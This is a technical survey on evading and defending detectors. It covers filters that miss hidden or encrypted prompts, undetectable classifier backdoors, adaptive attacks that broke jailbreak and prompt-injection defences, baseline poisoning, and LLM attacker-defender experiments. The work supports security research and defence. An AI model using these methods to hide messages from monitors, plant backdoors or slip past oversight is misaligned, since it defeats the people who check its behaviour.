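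Ball and colleagues also consider filters that read the model's answers. For every model there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof depends on choosing the standard of harm as well as the second model, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that standard in advance. Ball and colleagues point out that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The result therefore applies more to harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan with subtly discriminatory consequences, than to obvious harm, such as a stolen database.

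Ball and colleagues prove that a filter also fails if it rewrites every prompt to destroy hidden messages without looking for them, provided that some watermark survives the kinds of edits the filter makes. That condition may not hold for paraphrasing, which badly damaged the watermark that Sadasivan and colleagues tested. If no watermark survives paraphrasing, the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that paraphrases.

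Ball and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind works for every model. From this they draw the stronger conclusion that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and that external filters cannot make it safe. They justify considering only weak filters by asking why anyone with a trusted model of equal power would use the untrusted one. This is reasonable for a company choosing which model to run, but a defender against intruders doesn't choose the attacker's model and may have good reason to run an equally powerful detector.

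### Backdoors in the detector itself

A company that buys a trained detector has to trust whoever trained it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer who supplies a classifier with a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can get whatever answer they want by slightly changing the input. In the paper's example, a bank's loan classifier approves any applicant who changes a few digits of the amount requested. An intrusion detector with such a backdoor would clear any event that its trainer had altered using the key.

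Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure. If the buyer can only submit inputs and see the answers, no efficient test will find a single input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, and someone who has seen many signed inputs still cannot make a new one. The result applies to all models, including typical ones, and testing the classifier on old data will not reveal the backdoor. However, this construction does not try to hide the signature check from a buyer who reads the classifier's code.

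They also prove that a backdoor can survive full inspection of the code, weights and training data, though only for simple models. One is a network with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure but tampers with the random numbers. Properly drawn numbers follow a normal distribution in every direction. The tampered ones appear to do the same, but they bunch together at regular intervals along one secret direction. With enough samples the difference can be found in principle, but finding it efficiently would mean solving problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that some modern encryption assumes are hard. A similar proof for another kind of one-layer network relies on the assumed hardness of a different problem.

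The hardness applies to ordinary runs of these procedures, not just to a few unusual ones. It doesn't extend to the large networks now in use, and Quanta Magazine (2023) described the focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour. In the MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann (2026) ask whether a trainer can plant undetectable backdoors in any classifier or only in certain classes. The 2022 proofs show that any classifier will do if the buyer can only test it. They don't settle the question for a buyer who can inspect the classifier, or establish whether a backdoor that withstands inspection would survive further training. Such a backdoor also has a practical weakness. Activating it means adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it.

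### Catching the trigger when an attacker uses it

Deciding whether one input activates a backdoor is easier than inspecting a model for backdoors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model this easier task as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers yes or no to each. An input x\*, the trigger, is then drawn at random, and the attacker replaces f with a function f\* that gives a different answer on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can read the whole function and obtain examples of its answers.

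The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class the functions come from, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every combination of answers. For example, the functions that answer yes only inside one interval of a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. If the defender has unlimited time, the probability of error is at most a constant times the VC dimension times ε. With a dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a billion, this bound is one in a million times the constant.

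The defender relearns the function several times, each time from a sample too small to contain many of the altered answers, and runs the relearned versions on the input in question. If most of them give a different answer from the function he received, he raises an alert. The same method runs quickly for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

For functions in general, limiting the defender's computing time changes the result completely. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two versions with the same behaviour. If it and one-way functions exist, then in the class of all polynomial-size circuits, an attacker can alter the answer to a single input out of 2ⁿ so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin. A defender with unlimited time would almost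 never make a mistake. The theorem establishes only that the class contains such hard cases, and an ordinary trained network need not be one of them.

Some functions can be defended with much less work than relearning them would take. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. Consider trees with at most 1,000 leaves and inputs made of random bits. Each leaf 30 or more questions deep receives at most one input in 2³⁰, so fewer than one input in a million reaches that depth. Suppose that ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, and that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the altered tree. Every input that reaches both leaves changes its answer, and at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs do so. Therefore a + b must be at least 60, and because a is almost always below 30, b is almost always above it.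 If the defender raises an alert whenever an input reaches depth 30, false alarms and missed triggers will each occur less than once in a million cases.

This is anomaly detection applied to the inside of a computation, and it takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. But whether it works depends on where the defender looks. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a trigger that affects a single input. Written one way, the formula gives each component every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a detector that checked the components one by one would find nothing unusual. If the same formula is written differently, the trigger switches on a component that is off for almost every other input. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which are more general than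 decision trees.

The game also helps the defender because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, he could give the original and altered functions symmetrical roles, which would make detection impossible. Intruders normally choose their own time and route, so the positive results offer less protection against them than they may seem to.

### When a classifier may decline to answer

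The theorems so far leave the defender in difficulty whenever the attacker can disguise an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a more encouraging result for a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. The attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the classifier completely and may submit any inputs.

The defender trains a classifier on n labelled examples from the normal distribution P. He then receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs, some or all of them from the attacker, and looks for other classifiers that agree with his on the training data but disagree with it on many of the test inputs. He rejects the inputs where they disagree. If the correct labels come from a class of VC dimension D, then with high probability the share of normal inputs he rejects plus the share of test inputs he accepts and mislabels is at most on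 the order of √(D/n), up to logarithmic factors.

Imitation doesn't help this attacker much. The classifier has learned the correct label for inputs that resemble the training data, and the defender can reject the rest. The defender needs the batch to catch an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it indefinitely, because a single copy looks normal but a thousand copies in the same spot are suspicious. The method also works when the training data contain no malicious examples, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues connect with anomaly detection.

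The guarantee holds for every distribution and every attacker, but its conditions are hard to meet. The defender needs an efficient way to find the classifier in the class that best fits any given data, which is a hard problem for many classes. The defender also needs a great deal of data. To lower the bound to the 1 in 100,000 that the base rate requires, n would have to be around ten billion times D. Even for D = 1, that is about 27 years of events on a network with a million events a day.

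The condition that causes the most trouble for intrusion detection is that the correct label must depend only on the input. An intruder who opens a payroll file from an accountant's account may leave the same log entry as the accountant doing her job. If the entries are identical, a classifier that reads only the entry cannot label both events correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for some error of this kind, but if the best classifier in the class errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a total below the order of √η. With one ambiguous event in 10,000, that limit is about one in a hundred.

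### Detecting a bad input and correcting it

Classifying an altered input correctly is more useful than rejecting it, because someone still has to classify a rejected input. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that it is also only slightly harder when an attacker can change an input only by a limited distance. A detector that withstands changes up to distance ε can be converted into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, with the same error rate and no extra training data. The reverse conversion is also possible, but both conversions may take an impractical amount of computing.

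The proof resembles the theory of error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. When the detector rejects an input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. If the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, the search will find something, because the original is within range. Whatever it finds is within ε of the original, and a robust detector accepts no misclassified input within that distance, so the label is correct.

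Tramèr's theorem applies to every detector and every measure of distance. It ties detection to robust classification, a problem researchers have been unable to solve, but does not prove that detection is hard. Buyers can therefore use it to check extravagant claims. On a standard set of small images, the best classifiers kept about 79% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. A detector said to keep 90% at 8 levels would imply a classifier that keeps 90% at 4, well beyond anything known. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than the state of the art. He argued that these claims should be as surprising as the classifiers would be, because robustness so far seems limited more by data than by computing power. The theorem does not rule out efficient detectors for problems where robust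 classification is hard only computationally. It also may not help against an attacker who mimics normal behavior through a completely different sequence of actions, since that need not be a small change in any useful sense.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares detection with correction when both have to be efficient. For classification, the two are equivalent up to constant factors in the error rates. A defender who can correct a batch of answers can also detect an attack by comparing the corrected answers with the model's original ones. If they differ a lot, the originals must contain many mistakes, because each input has only one correct label.

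This argument fails for tasks such as writing, where two good answers may have nothing in common. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this type in which the defender can correct the model's answer to an attacker's input but can't detect the attack. The task's inputs come in levels of difficulty, and a model trained on K examples can handle levels up to about K. An attacker with far fewer examples can use the model itself to produce an input slightly too hard for it. Encryption makes this input look like any other, so the defender can't tell that anything is wrong. But after the input arrives, the defender can collect about √K fresh examples, or roughly a thousand for a model trained on a million, and use them to improve the model enough to answer correctly. The proof requires several advanced cryptographic tools and establishes only that one such task exists.

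Gluch and colleagues also prove that if an attacker has roughly the square of the defender's computing resources, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender in the class. The theorem does not determine which a given task has, and intrusion detection could have either. For generative tasks, an attacker with a smaller lead may have no such universal attack, because a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model.

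A defender can also correct for some backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) run the suspect classifier on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. A small secret change to the input then has little effect on the result, even if the classifier has a backdoor. The method fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate on honest inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. According to Christiano and colleagues, it shows that a defender who can only query the suspect model can efficiently obtain answers that are accurate on average if the functions are nearly linear or nearly polynomial.

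### From the theorems to security logs

In Ball and colleagues' theorems about prompts, the model behind the filter decodes the hidden request and obeys it. An ordinary file server does not do this. An intruder can encrypt his traffic so that a network monitor cannot tell it from anyone else's, but to copy the payroll file he has to get the server to open it, and the server can log which file it opened. A defender who collects telemetry on the machine that carries out the commands, where encryption does not hide them, avoids these particular impossibility results but still has to answer the statistical question of how closely the intruder's actions resemble normal ones.

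The defender loses this advantage if the intruder takes over the machine completely enough to control its logs. He also loses some of it if the company runs an AI agent that reads incoming messages and acts on them. Even without cryptography, the agent may be able to interpret an instruction that a smaller filter in front of it can't. But the agent still has to open files and send messages through systems that the company can monitor, so the defender has a second chance to detect the attack after the filter fails.

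A time-lock puzzle defeats a filter that has to answer quickly, but a security team can keep its logs and spend weeks analyzing them. The team may then discover what happened, though too late to prevent it. Extra time doesn't help with a message that the attacker has encrypted with a secret key, unless an investigator finds the key.

Hiding a message in the ways these proofs describe does not require a particularly capable language model. The theorems measure strength in computing steps, and hiding a message takes few of them. The strongest model therefore gives an attacker no new cryptographic protection, although it may help him find a program on the defender's side that will decode and carry out his instructions.

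The backdoor theorems apply to security most directly, because the dishonest party acts before the detector is installed. A vendor, or an intruder in the vendor's offices, could supply a detector that performs perfectly on every test the buyer can run but ignores any event that carries the right signature. The buyer's best protection is probably a second detector from an unconnected source, since there is no reason to expect a signature made for one to work on the other.

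## Attackers who test the detector and defenders who retrain it

A second detector helps only until the attacker obtains a copy of it too. The results so far mostly concern one detector facing one attack. Real attackers and defenders can each change their methods after seeing what the other does, and the side that moves last has a large advantage. If the detector stays the same, the attacker can keep searching for attacks it misses. The defender can disrupt that search by retraining the detector, but a detector that learns from new events may also learn from events the attacker created.

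### The cost of searching

Suppose each variation of an attack has an independent 1% chance of getting past a detector. An attacker who tries 500 variations on an offline copy has a 99% chance of finding one that works. If he tests them on the live network instead, his first attempt has a 99% chance of raising an alert.

A live search is cheaper when the intruder can start with something harmless and work upwards. Take the file counter again, and suppose its threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 files a day. The intruder makes one attempt a day and learns each time whether he raised an alert. With t attempts and at most k alerts, he can distinguish at most

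C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k)

thresholds, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of t. To be sure of finding the right one among 1,000, he needs the following:

| Alerts he can afford | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit | 10 |

Finding the exact threshold can take an intruder almost three years if the defender expels him at the first alert, but at most 45 days if an analyst closes that alert as a false alarm. The intruder may not need the exact threshold, but he also has to guess from the defender's reactions whether he raised an alert.

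Automated searches against language models can take far more attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) mentions a well-known method that uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. If each query had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an alert, the defender would receive about 256 alerts during the search. Query limits therefore offer real protection against this kind of attack, as long as the attacker can't run the search somewhere else.

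### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

In 2017 David Wagner, who had helped develop the mimicry attacks of 2002, and Nicholas Carlini examined ten detectors of adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors by designing new attacks that searched for inputs that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

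Florian Tramèr and colleagues did much the same in 2020 with 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, notes that each of these defences had already survived repeated attacks in earlier tests, so the study discredited the tests as well as the defences. A defence may survive its designers' attacks only because they did not search hard enough for one that works.

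Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get around the model's refusal. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

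In all the adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them by how the defended system responded, and used the promising ones to propose more. Depending on the defence, the candidates came from a language model that improved through reinforcement learning, from a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the changes, or from calculations with the model's own parameters. More than 500 people also devised attacks in an online competition. Against most of the defences, over 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Two defences that emphasise the user's instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed collection, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

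Four of the 12 defences were detectors that screen text for attacks. After each attempt, the attacker saw the detector's verdict and confidence score. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging much harmless text. This is another case of mimicry, except that an automated search found the disguise.

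Another of the defences, MELON, tests whether an AI agent is still working for its user by running it a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction behind that action probably did not come from the user. An attacker who knew nothing about this method succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew it in full succeeded 95%. Keeping the method secret therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, which is useful but far from enough.

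Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that the defences are not robust, but don't show how much each would slow a real attacker. The researchers agree that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. Human skill still made a difference in 2025, though a stronger model might supply some of that skill.

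One of the four detectors, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The other three were trained on known attacks as well as harmless text, so they were not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* describes a strict anomaly detector, trained only on about 206,000 safe examples because new attacks keep appearing that no training set contains. The detector groups the internal states that these examples produce in a language model, and scores a new case by its distance from the nearest group or by how poorly a model of that group can reconstruct it. On the five larger models in the test, its two versions detected between 26% and 72% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test attacks came from fixed collections, so these figures don't measure how well the detector works against attackers who adapt.

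The paper also measured what happens when the defender adapts. On two kinds of harmless text absent from training, the simpler version's AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750 (guessing gives 0.5). Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones raised it to at least 0.962 on all six models. A few examples of a new attack may therefore be enough to restore good detection. But the adjustment and the test used attacks from the same collections, so the attacker did not respond to the adjustment. Nasr and colleagues measured the reverse, with an attacker who adapts to a fixed defender. Neither experiment shows who gains when both sides keep adapting.

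### Moving the baseline

Retraining also lets an attacker change the baseline so that his attack looks normal. Axelsson listed this danger in 2000, and in 2009 Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated it on a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links between regional networks. The detector learned the usual traffic patterns from recent data. An attacker who added a moderate amount of extra traffic during training could make a later attack much more likely to escape detection. He could also increase the extra traffic gradually over several rounds of training.

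Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov worked out how fast an attacker can move the baseline of a simple detector of this type. Suppose the baseline is a point m, and the detector accepts any event within a distance R of it. After each accepted event, m moves 1/n of the way towards that event. The attacker does best by placing every event at the edge of the accepted region, which moves m by R/n each time. Moving the baseline by D times the radius therefore takes nD events. If n is 1,000, moving it by ten radii takes 10,000 events.

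A detector that averages all its past data is much harder to move. Each new event counts for less than the one before, so t events move the baseline by only about R·ln(1 + t/n). Moving it by ten radii would take n(e¹⁰ − 1) events, or about 22 million. But this detector is equally slow to accept a legitimate change.

The attacker's progress also depends on how much of the data he controls. If a share ν of the accepted events are his and the rest are harmless, the harmless events keep pulling the baseline back. The two effects balance when the baseline has moved by

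R·ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 10% of the events can move the baseline by at most a ninth of the radius, however long he continues, and one who supplies half can move it by at most the whole radius. These limits assume that the harmless events stay centred on the original baseline and that the detector keeps accepting them.

The patient file thief is in a better position, because his files are part of every day's count, so he can influence all the data. A running total caught him on the fifth day when he took 20 files a day, but only because the baseline stayed fixed. Suppose the baseline is now the average of the previous 30 days, and he starts with nothing and raises his daily theft by one file every ten days. The baseline lags behind the rise in his thefts by only about 1.5 files, while the daily count has a standard deviation of 10. Even comparing one 30-day total with the previous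 one gives a score of only about 1.6. In a year he takes about 6,500 files. With the original baseline, the running total would have crossed the threshold of 4 after about three months, when he had taken about 390 files.

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a detector based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values, and found that the added traffic had little effect on it. The median is the simplest example. If the employee's counts follow a normal distribution and an intruder inflates the count on a tenth of the days, the median moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations, or 1.4 files, however large the inflated counts are. But this doesn't stop the patient thief, because adding a little to every count moves the median as much as the mean. Robust statistics work best when the attacker's events are a minority and separate from everyone else's.

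A frozen reference baseline catches slow changes, but the defender can't rely on it alone. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, trained a detector on one day of telemetry from 12 Windows machines. It raised almost no false alerts on other harmless events from the same period. A week later, its false-positive rate on two machines that were not under attack was about 24%, and it fell to about 5% over the next two days. On a network with a million harmless events a day, these rates would produce between 47,000 and 244,000 false alerts a day. It is more practical to let one baseline adapt and raise the daily alerts, and to compare it with an old copy every few months. An analyst can then ask why a particular account's behavior has changed so much. There are far fewer accounts than events, and a new job or project will often explain the change.

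Sharing a detector creates a further risk. Hoffman describes an antivirus vendor that continually retrains its system on data from many customers, so events on one network affect the protection of another. An attacker who can't reach the victim's data might therefore be able to influence the victim's detector through another customer, or by becoming a customer himself.

### Detection as a game

Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004 that designers should treat classification as a game, because the data change in response to the classifier. In their model, the attacker pays to alter his attack and the defender pays for mistakes. A simple version has the attacker choose the form of attack x that gives the largest value of

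V·(1 − d(x)) − c(x),

where V is what an undetected attack is worth to him, d(x) is the detection rate for that form and c(x) is the cost of producing it.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, and the detector catches its plain form 90% of the time and a disguised form 10% of the time. If the disguise costs c, the plain form is worth 10 on average and the disguised form 90 − c, so the attacker will use the disguise if c is less than 80. Sommer and Paxson, who were relaxed about evasion, in effect assumed that this cost was usually too high. A capable model lowers it, so the same detector may protect a network less well even though neither of its detection rates has changed.

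The defender can retrain the detector to recognise the disguise, but this may make it worse at recognising undisguised attacks. Hoffman gives the example of a system that looks for traffic between malware and the servers controlling it. In an extreme case, the retrained detector might catch disguised traffic 90% of the time and undisguised traffic only 10% of the time. The attacker would then go back to undisguised traffic. An attacker who knows whether the defender is using the original detector or the retrained one would escape 90% of the time in either case.

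The defender does better by keeping both detectors and secretly choosing between them at random each day. Each form of attack then has a 50% chance of detection, and if disguise takes little effort, the attacker can't improve his chances by switching forms. An offline copy doesn't help him much here either, because he can learn from it what both detectors are and how likely each is to be used, but not which one is running today. Running both detectors all the time would catch even more attacks, but it would also combine their false alerts, and when attacks are rare, that may be more false alerts than the defender can handle.

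This advantage disappears if the attacker finds a form that passes both detectors. The attacker may well find one, since Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several safeguards. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Real defenders rarely know what an attack is worth to the attacker, or how much a new model has reduced the cost of disguising it.

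### Experiments with an active defender

Two experiments from 2026 tested an adaptive attacker against a defender that tries to detect it during the attack. Luo built an attack program, a detector and an isolated laboratory of cloned virtual machines to test them against each other. Neither side used a large language model. The main part of the detector had 0.88 million parameters. The attack program had about 220,000 for making decisions and another 3.3 million for estimating how much pressure the defence was putting on it. When that estimate rose, the program slowed down, and after repeated alerts it could replace itself with a copy that looked different. It completed a full set of tasks on a machine running four existing security products, and none of them detected it.

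Luo's detector describes each event by eight properties, such as the program involved and the time since the last event, and flags combinations that are improbable in context. It also measures how regularly a program acts. Ordinary programs tend to act in bursts separated by long gaps, while the attack program originally acted at a fairly steady pace.

Luo improved the detector by hand over three rounds. In the first round, it flagged 94% of the attack program's events, but also 52% of harmless events. Training it on seven machines instead of one, then calibrating it for 20 minutes on each new machine, lowered the false-positive rate on new machines to 3.84%, with a detection rate of 93%. That would still produce 38,400 false alerts per million harmless events, and in another measurement the complete system flagged about 25% of harmless events.

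The next test showed that the attack program could escape the timing check while keeping the same average pace, although Luo had expected the irregular timing to make it less efficient. But its commands remained slightly unusual, and the detector flagged about 9% of its events as improbable, compared with 2.7% of harmless events. Over one batch of events, that came to about 32 flags, when chance would have given 9.5. Luo calculated that about 240 events are enough to catch the program 90% of the time with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Slowing down does not change that number if the defender keeps counting, which agrees with the earlier argument about repeated observations. The defender's advantage would shrink if the attacker chose more ordinary commands.

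Luo then ran several generations of competition between variants of the attack program. The defender's patrols killed any variant they found, and occasional sweeps removed files that matched known traits of the program:

| Generation | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules and signatures | Every variant survived, with no alerts |
| 2 | Patrols every 90 seconds, sweep after 300 seconds | None of 9 variants survived |
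| 3 | Same patrols, sweep postponed to 900 seconds | The longest-lived of 8 variants lasted 468 seconds |
| 4 | Same patrols, sweep after 480 seconds | One of 8 variants survived all three runs, another survived two |

The successful variant in the last generation went undetected through six patrols and completed its tasks. It combined irregular timing with a different place on the disk, and Luo had theorized that both were ways to escape. Luo regards this as strong evidence for the theory because blind selection found the same combination. That seems too generous, since there were only eight variants and one already combined the two changes, so there was very little for selection to find.

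Luo concludes that the defender has the long-term advantage. The defender gained in the rounds of manual improvement, but the attacker gained in the generations that followed, and the last generation ended with a variant the defence could not stop. Luo had planned a countermeasure but not yet tested it. The runs also lasted only ten minutes, and one person built both the attacker and the defender.

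In *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the attacker, the defender and a judge all use the same large language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker starts inside a Windows network and has 8 to 12 rounds to reach a goal such as stealing passwords or copying data. After each move, the defender reads the logs and reports whether it has detected an intrusion. The judge then scores the defender's evidence, and if the score is at least 75 out of 100, the attacker's results for that round don't count.

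Zheng and Zhu tried three levels of defence. The weakest defender reads logs that also contain normal activity and has no signatures. The middle one has four signatures and logs without the normal activity. The strongest also has information about the attacker's usual methods and a history of earlier detections. For comparison, Zheng and Zhu tested three other attackers: Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, an assistant called PentestGPT whose commands a person carries out, and Aurora, which writes its whole attack plan in advance. Each attacker played 100 games at each level, with these success rates:

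| Attacker | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Comparing ZERO-APT with Aurora shows how much an attacker gains from being able to respond to detection. Aurora does almost as well as ZERO-APT against a weak defender but never succeeds against the strongest, because it can't change its plan after being detected. ZERO-APT's attacker receives the judge's ruling, including the evidence that exposed it, and changes its plan accordingly. When Zheng and Zhu removed this feedback and merged the attacker's separate planning stages, its success rate fell from 79% to 42% across a mixture of defence levels. They made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

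The strongest defender used the same model as the middle one but also knew the attacker's methods, which lowered the attacker's success rate from 77% to 52%. Defenders may therefore gain a good deal from better information even if they can't get a better model.

The setting differs from a real network in some ways that help the defender and others that help the attacker. The two stronger defenders read logs that contained no normal activity, so they did not face the base-rate problem. The weakest defender did face it, and on Zheng and Zhu's measure it had a true-positive rate of only 3.3% and a false-positive rate of 47.8%. The attacker, unlike a real intruder, receives a written explanation of how it was caught and stays in the network to try again. The defender does not learn from one game to the next, so ZERO-APT tests the attacker's ability to adapt much more than the defender's.

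### Which advantages survive an offline copy

Luo gives three reasons why repeated competition should favour the defender. One is that the defender can get information more easily. He can train as often as he likes on recorded data, which in Luo's case included 884,000 harmless events. An attacker on a live network risks discovery with every test, and learns from a ten-minute run only whether a variant survived. Luo estimates that the defender can learn 10,000 to 100,000 times faster and believes that better algorithms will not narrow the gap.

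This advantage depends on the attacker having no copy of the detector. Luo's attack program learned by competing against real security tools on eight cloned machines that one command could restore. A criminal group can build the same kind of laboratory, and Luo has published the detector and its models. A failed test there takes a few minutes of computing time and doesn't alert the defender.

The attacker still lacks the victim's local baseline. Luo's measurements suggest this matters, but less than a defender might hope. When Luo moved a detector from one type of machine to another without recalibrating it, its false-positive rate was 92%, so an attacker's copy with the wrong baseline can be very misleading. But a detector trained on several machines together had an average false-positive rate of 3.4% on a machine left out of training. Much of what counts as normal is evidently common to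 many machines. That helps a vendor sell one detector to many customers, but also helps an attacker who practises on a varied collection of his own machines.

Luo makes an exception for human attackers, who can test a plan in their heads without touching the network. A capable language model can do this too. In one ZERO-APT game, the defender caught the attacker using a trusted Windows program to gain higher privileges. The attacking model estimated that related methods had more than an 80% chance of being detected, and switched to a different approach without trying them. An attacker with a strong model may therefore need fewer live tests, even without a copy of the detector.

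Another of Luo's reasons is that the defender can control what the attacker learns, for example by using decoys or pretending not to have noticed an intrusion. Luo did not test this, since the defence in the laboratory always gave true responses. An attacker with an offline copy of the detector can reliably learn how it behaves, and false signals on the live network can't undo that. But they can still mislead him about anything the copy doesn't contain, such as what is normal on this network, which accounts an analyst is watching and whether anybody has read the alert. Hiding a detector's confidence scores also makes sense, although the human participants in the competition often succeeded with very limited feedback.

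The last reason is that each update makes some of the attacker's knowledge obsolete. This helps against an attacker who can only experiment on the live network. If he can obtain every update, the benefit depends on how quickly he can find a new way through. Suppose his search takes a day. With monthly updates, he has a working attack for 29 days out of 30, and with weekly updates, for 6 days out of 7. The defender would need to update about once a day to keep him out, and a stronger model could shorten the search further. The attacker may not even need a new search, because an input that deceives one model will often deceive others trained for the same task, as Hoffman notes. Updates based on recent telemetry also give him more opportunities to move the baseline. Changes that never leave the defender's network, such as a new local threshold or a secret random choice between detectors, are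 more useful because the attacker can't download and test them.

Luo would rather defenders spend their money on restricting outgoing connections and movement between machines than on ever larger detectors, and describes the race to build larger detectors as the one investment in which the difference in costs favours the attacker. The restrictions slow the attacker's experiments and shorten the time he has to learn from them.

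## Language models as readers of security alerts

A defender who keeps the detector small can still use a large model to read its alerts. If that model can close most of the false alerts before a person sees them, the defender can lower the detector's threshold and catch more attacks.

### How the stages work together

A detector that uses little compute scores every event and flags a small share. Software then groups the flagged events that concern the same person, account or machine into one alert. A language model reads the alert, the events behind it and some background, such as the account owner's job and working hours. In some systems it can also search the logs. It then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. In the simulated company that Jérémy Canale built for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, about 420,000 events a day produce 4,700 signals, which lead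 to 85 alerts for the language model to read.

The main argument for having language models read security alerts is that defenders can set thresholds that raise alerts sooner if AI makes false alarms less work to inspect (Lohn, 2026, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*).

Suppose the file counter raises an alert only on unusually high counts, and the counts follow a normal distribution. The threshold has to be 4.3 standard deviations above the mean to keep the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000. An intruder who adds four standard deviations, or 40 files, to the day's count has a 40% chance of triggering an alert. If a language model closes 90% of the false alerts, the defender can lower the threshold to 3.7 standard deviations without sending analysts more false alerts. The intruder then triggers an alert 61% of the time. But the language model also closes some true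 alerts by mistake. If it passes on fewer than about 65% of true alerts, the defender would do better with the stricter threshold and no language model.

Lohn's mathematical model shows how much may depend on this. An attacker has to break n separate defences and keeps trying each one until it fails. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices it with probability q. On average the attacker makes n(1 − p)/p unsuccessful attempts, so his chance of remaining unnoticed is roughly

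(1 − q)^(n(1 − p)/p).

With 15 defences, and p and q both at 5%, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is below 5%. Doubling q to 10% reduces that chance to about one in 100 million. But if a language model closed half of the true alerts, q would halve and about 70 of the 100,000 attackers would get through. These figures are so extreme because the formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being discovered, which is doubtful when one model reads all the alerts.

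### What it costs to read everything

Suppose a network logs 100 million events a day, each event takes 200 tokens to describe, and a language model costs $2 per million input tokens. Reading every event would cost $40,000 a day. If a filter first selects 0.1% of the events, reading those would cost $40 a day. The $2 price is an assumption, and the totals change in proportion to it. The two Google models that Canale tested cost $0.0008 and $0.009 per call, about a tenfold difference.

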